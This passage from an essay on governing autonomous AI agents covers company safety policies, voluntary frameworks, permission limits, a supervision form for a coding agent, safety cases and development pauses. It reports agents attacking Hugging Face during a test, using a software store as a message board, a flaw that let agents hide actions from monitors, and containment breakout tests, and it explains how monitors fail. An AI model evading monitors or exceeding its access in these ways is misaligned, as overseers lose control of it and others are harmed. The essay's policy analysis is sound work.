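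| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain catastrophic risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor has such a model and its safeguards are weak or unknown | None |

The missing commitment matters most when companies are in a close race and know little about one another's safeguards. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

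"Highly capable" also has a demanding definition. It applies if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if automated research plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would produce two years' gains in one year, or 81-fold. An agent could exceed its authority and do great harm long before progress reached that rate, and neither commitment to delay would apply.

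GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, supports part of the change. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment a company won't keep, and values the new reports, though they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI also fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The change also weakens an incentive. One of the people who developed the idea of such policies recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they wanted a "forcing function". A company that can't train its next model until its safeguards are ready has an urgent reason to finish them. That reason is weaker if the condition can be lifted because of what competitors do.

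Anthropic can still choose to stop, and says it would strongly consider doing so in situations the policy doesn't cover. Shortly after going public, it postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident or specific concern had prompted the delay, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. This is good evidence that a leading developer will accept a delay it isn't obliged to make, but customers and governments can't rely on it to do so again.

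### Voluntary rules beyond the company

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 for organisations of every kind. NIST asks them to define and document human oversight, to decide who can override or deactivate a system that no longer performs as intended, and to plan for monitoring, incident response and recovery. If a system presents catastrophic risks, NIST advises them to stop development and deployment safely until they can manage those risks. It sets no minimum speed or success rate for these measures, so an organisation could assign somebody to deactivate its agents without finding out how long this takes.

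On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An outside auditor could still be useful if it tested whether a company's controls both exist and work.

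Neither the frameworks nor the accord sets out how separate organisations would respond together, which Mengesha calls the coordination gap. He says developers' policies contain firm commitments to halt, which is no longer true of Anthropic's. His main criticism doesn't depend on this, because a company can have a good rule for withholding its own model but no plan for working with the victim of an attack.

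His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. In a scenario like the Hugging Face attack, it might find that the victim planned to contact a developer's security team while the developer planned to wait for a formal report.

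Companies have reasons to resist this, because detailed plans reduce their freedom to decide later and a public plan might help an attacker. Mengesha would therefore restrict access to the plans and reward good ones, for example with easier access to public computing resources. Companies could also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. The registry remains a proposal, and its value would depend on whether drills exposed plans that nobody could carry out.

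### Limiting what an agent can reach

Stix and colleagues propose to reduce the danger without waiting for better knowledge of what models can do or want to do. An organisation would examine three things:

- **Deployment context:** whether the setting is high-stakes, and whether one failure could spread to connected systems.
- **Affordances:** whether the agent needs each tool or connection for its task, and what else it could do with it.
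- **Permissions:** the least authority with which the agent can complete the task.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), in force since 12 November, adds controls for customers who use Claude to act autonomously in the physical world. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, a qualified person must observe these actions and be able to stop them.

Permission limits work even if the agent ignores instructions, but they depend on people foreseeing what each connection makes possible. OpenAI's agents, for example, used their software store as a message board. Stix and colleagues' method would require the organisation to list every action that such access enables. People would then be less likely to miss one, though the list will never be complete for an agent that can write its own programs.

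Organisations will also want to grant more access as agents improve. Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have or could obtain enough access and capability to cause loss of control if something triggered it. The trigger could be a bad goal, or an ordinary malfunction in a system whose goals are good. They consider it highly unlikely that society will never face such a trigger, because even a small yearly chance adds up over decades. The argument is theoretical, however, and the yearly chance doesn't have to stay constant. They conclude that permission limits need to be backed by monitoring and emergency plans for as long as the vulnerability lasts.

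### Documenting supervision for a coding agent

A company can check whether its safeguards are compatible by writing down what each one assumes. Manheim and Homewood designed a seven-field form for this. For example, a payroll software company that uses an agent to fix bugs might fill in the form as follows for two of its safeguards.

| Field | Restricted access | Monitor that can pause a session |
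|---|---|---|
| Method | The agent works on a copy of the program | Software reads the agent's actions and pauses suspicious sessions |
| Time and type | Before operation; technical control | During operation; oversight that triggers a control |
| Risks addressed | The agent deletes or alters live payroll data | The agent goes beyond its task or ignores a restriction |
| Human involvement | An engineer decides whether to release each change | An engineer on call decides whether a paused session may continue |
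| Feasibility conditions | The agent has no keys to the live system and can't change its own permissions | The monitor sees all delegated work, an engineer answers within 15 minutes, and the agent can do nothing irreversible before the pause |
| Failure modes | Somebody leaves a live key in the copied files, or approves a harmful change | The monitor misses an action, or engineers resume sessions without checking |
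| Review plan | Check access monthly and after every new tool or model | Plant test failures monthly and record how many the monitor catches and how fast people respond |

The feasibility conditions show that the monitor is an adequate safeguard only while the agent's access is restricted. If an engineer later gives the agent a key to the live database, the agent could delete records before the monitor reacts, even though the monitor still works as before. Whoever issues keys can learn this from the form before granting one.

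The form has no entry for an engineer who watches the agent write code, because Manheim and Homewood don't consider such real-time oversight meaningful. Even the developers of a complex program often don't understand the effects of a change, so automated tests and, where possible, formal proofs are better checks. The company would need another form for harmful changes that pass those tests, perhaps listing a gradual release that starts with a few customers and a rehearsed rollback.

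The monitor resembles one that OpenAI introduced for its long-running model. It can pause a session and alert the user, who may continue the work after a false alarm. This keeps the agent useful, but repeated false alarms could lead users to continue automatically, so the review plan needs planted failures.

A company could also fill in the form for show. Manheim and Homewood want the documentation to be public or open to outside reviewers, and they call unsupported claims of oversight "safety-washing". They also recognise that powerful AI systems may pose risks nobody has thought of, which a company cannot list on the form. The form is still useful because it makes the company state which risks its safeguards address, so a reviewer can see which are missing.

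### Safety cases before training or release

A safety case links a claim about the whole system to arguments and evidence. It is meant to show whether the safeguards are sufficient together, which separate forms don't do. Aviation and nuclear companies already use safety cases, and the UK AI Security Institute has advocated them for AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further than most proposals by arguing that structured safety documentation should be required before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The documents would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents.

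By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and a safety review at each of three stages: research, internal use and external release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment. These attempts are better evidence of control than a test of the model's good behaviour, because they test whether the containment would hold if the model misbehaved.

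Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is an example of a detailed argument. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. It claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment exists, so the argument depends heavily on the models having acceptable goals. To illustrate with invented figures, a 2% chance of such misalignment and safeguards that worked 60% of the time would leave a 0.8% risk. If the chance were actually 10%, the remaining risk would be 4%. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale, so a case for one model may not hold for its successor.

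OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A weak safety case could give false confidence, especially if the company both writes and approves it. Outside reviewers can reduce this risk. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

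Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a report only when the report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits information readers need to judge the risk, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body in Anthropic's governance, asks for it. If the company relies mainly on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, its board and the Trust must approve the report. This gives more people a chance to object, but all of them are part of the company's governance.

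### Whether to build some systems at all

Under a safety-case approach, a company may build a system if its argument that the system is safe is good enough. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) instead proposes a limit on the design, arguing that risks to people grow as they give systems more control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled et al., 2025) defends a similar position. It distinguishes systems that achieve set goals, systems that also adapt to changes in their environment, and systems that can develop their own objectives. It would forbid the last kind unless there is responsible human oversight, and it sets no end date for the ban because some of its arguments don't depend on the state of technology.

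Autonomy is a matter of degree, so a ban needs a clear boundary. Adewumi and colleagues' boundary would miss important cases, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while working on a test that people had given them. An agent can choose harmful means without choosing its own goal. The exception for responsible oversight also brings back the problem the ban was supposed to solve, since companies would disagree about whether their oversight is good enough. A limit on what an agent may do without approval would be easier to check, because an inspector can find out whether an agent is able to delete backups more easily than whether it has developed an objective.

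In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Developers would have to show that the system is controllable before building it, instead of building it and correcting it later.

The best objection is that the condition for lifting the ban might be impossible to meet, because nobody can test a superintelligence that nobody is allowed to build. Supporters can reply that evidence could come from proofs about restricted designs and from experiments in which weaker systems supervise stronger ones. If that evidence never became convincing, they would want to keep the ban. Enforcement is a more serious difficulty, because governments would have to agree on which systems the ban covers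 and check that no laboratory was building one secretly. A ban in one country would slow its own companies but leave everyone exposed to a system built elsewhere.

### Pacing development

Pacing would slow development without setting a permanent limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The evaluators could also supply information Anthropic lacks about whether its competitors have strong safeguards. If companies trust the evaluators to confirm that a rival is waiting, they can much more easily keep their own promises to wait.

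Extra time makes a system safer only if the company uses it well. HuffPost Greece reports that Anthropic is moving dozens of employees from new models to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards, and may extend its delay if it isn't satisfied in January. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives similar reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's pause after the September incident lasted 11 days, during which its agents found previously unknown flaws in its defences. The company fixed these and decided for itself when it had done enough to resume training, which it did on 1 October and announced on 23 October.

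### Weighing the costs

Stronger requirements delay products that people may need. A medical agent that waits six months for approval can't help patients during those months, and some may suffer as a result. Restrictions also reduce what an agent can do after release. These losses are often easier to estimate than the harm a restriction prevents, which may give companies too strong a reason to proceed.

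OpenAI's new monitoring requires roughly 20% extra computing power, according to The Next Web, which is a substantial expense on a large training run. Delaying a model can cost much more. Suppose that a six-week delay costs a company €300 million, and that a serious failure would cause €10 billion of harm. For society, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of failure by more than 3 percentage points. If the company would have to pay only €1 billion of the damage, the delay is worthwhile for the company only if the reduction is more than 30 points. Mengesha describes the same difference between private and social returns, and expects it to lead companies to invest too little in resilience.

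Competition makes this worse when each company doubts that others will show restraint. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate agreements, in which groups must contribute enough to avoid a disaster. When players don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among people who want to cooperate. AI companies don't know exactly where the danger lies either. Public thresholds and outside evaluators could reduce companies' uncertainty about each other more than their uncertainty about the technology.

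Some failures appear only in real use, as advocates of iterative deployment argue. Requiring proof against every failure before release would therefore amount to a ban, but accepting ordinary test results would miss failures that no test covers. A more workable rule would require limits on the harm that an undetected failure can do. The payroll company would have to show that its coding agent can't reach anything it could irreversibly damage before somebody stops it, without having to predict every mistake the agent will make. It could rehearse this on a copy of its systems before granting a new permission. For a general-purpose agent with access to many organisations' systems, a realistic rehearsal may be impossible, and the developer would then have to withhold the access or accept a risk it hasn't measured.
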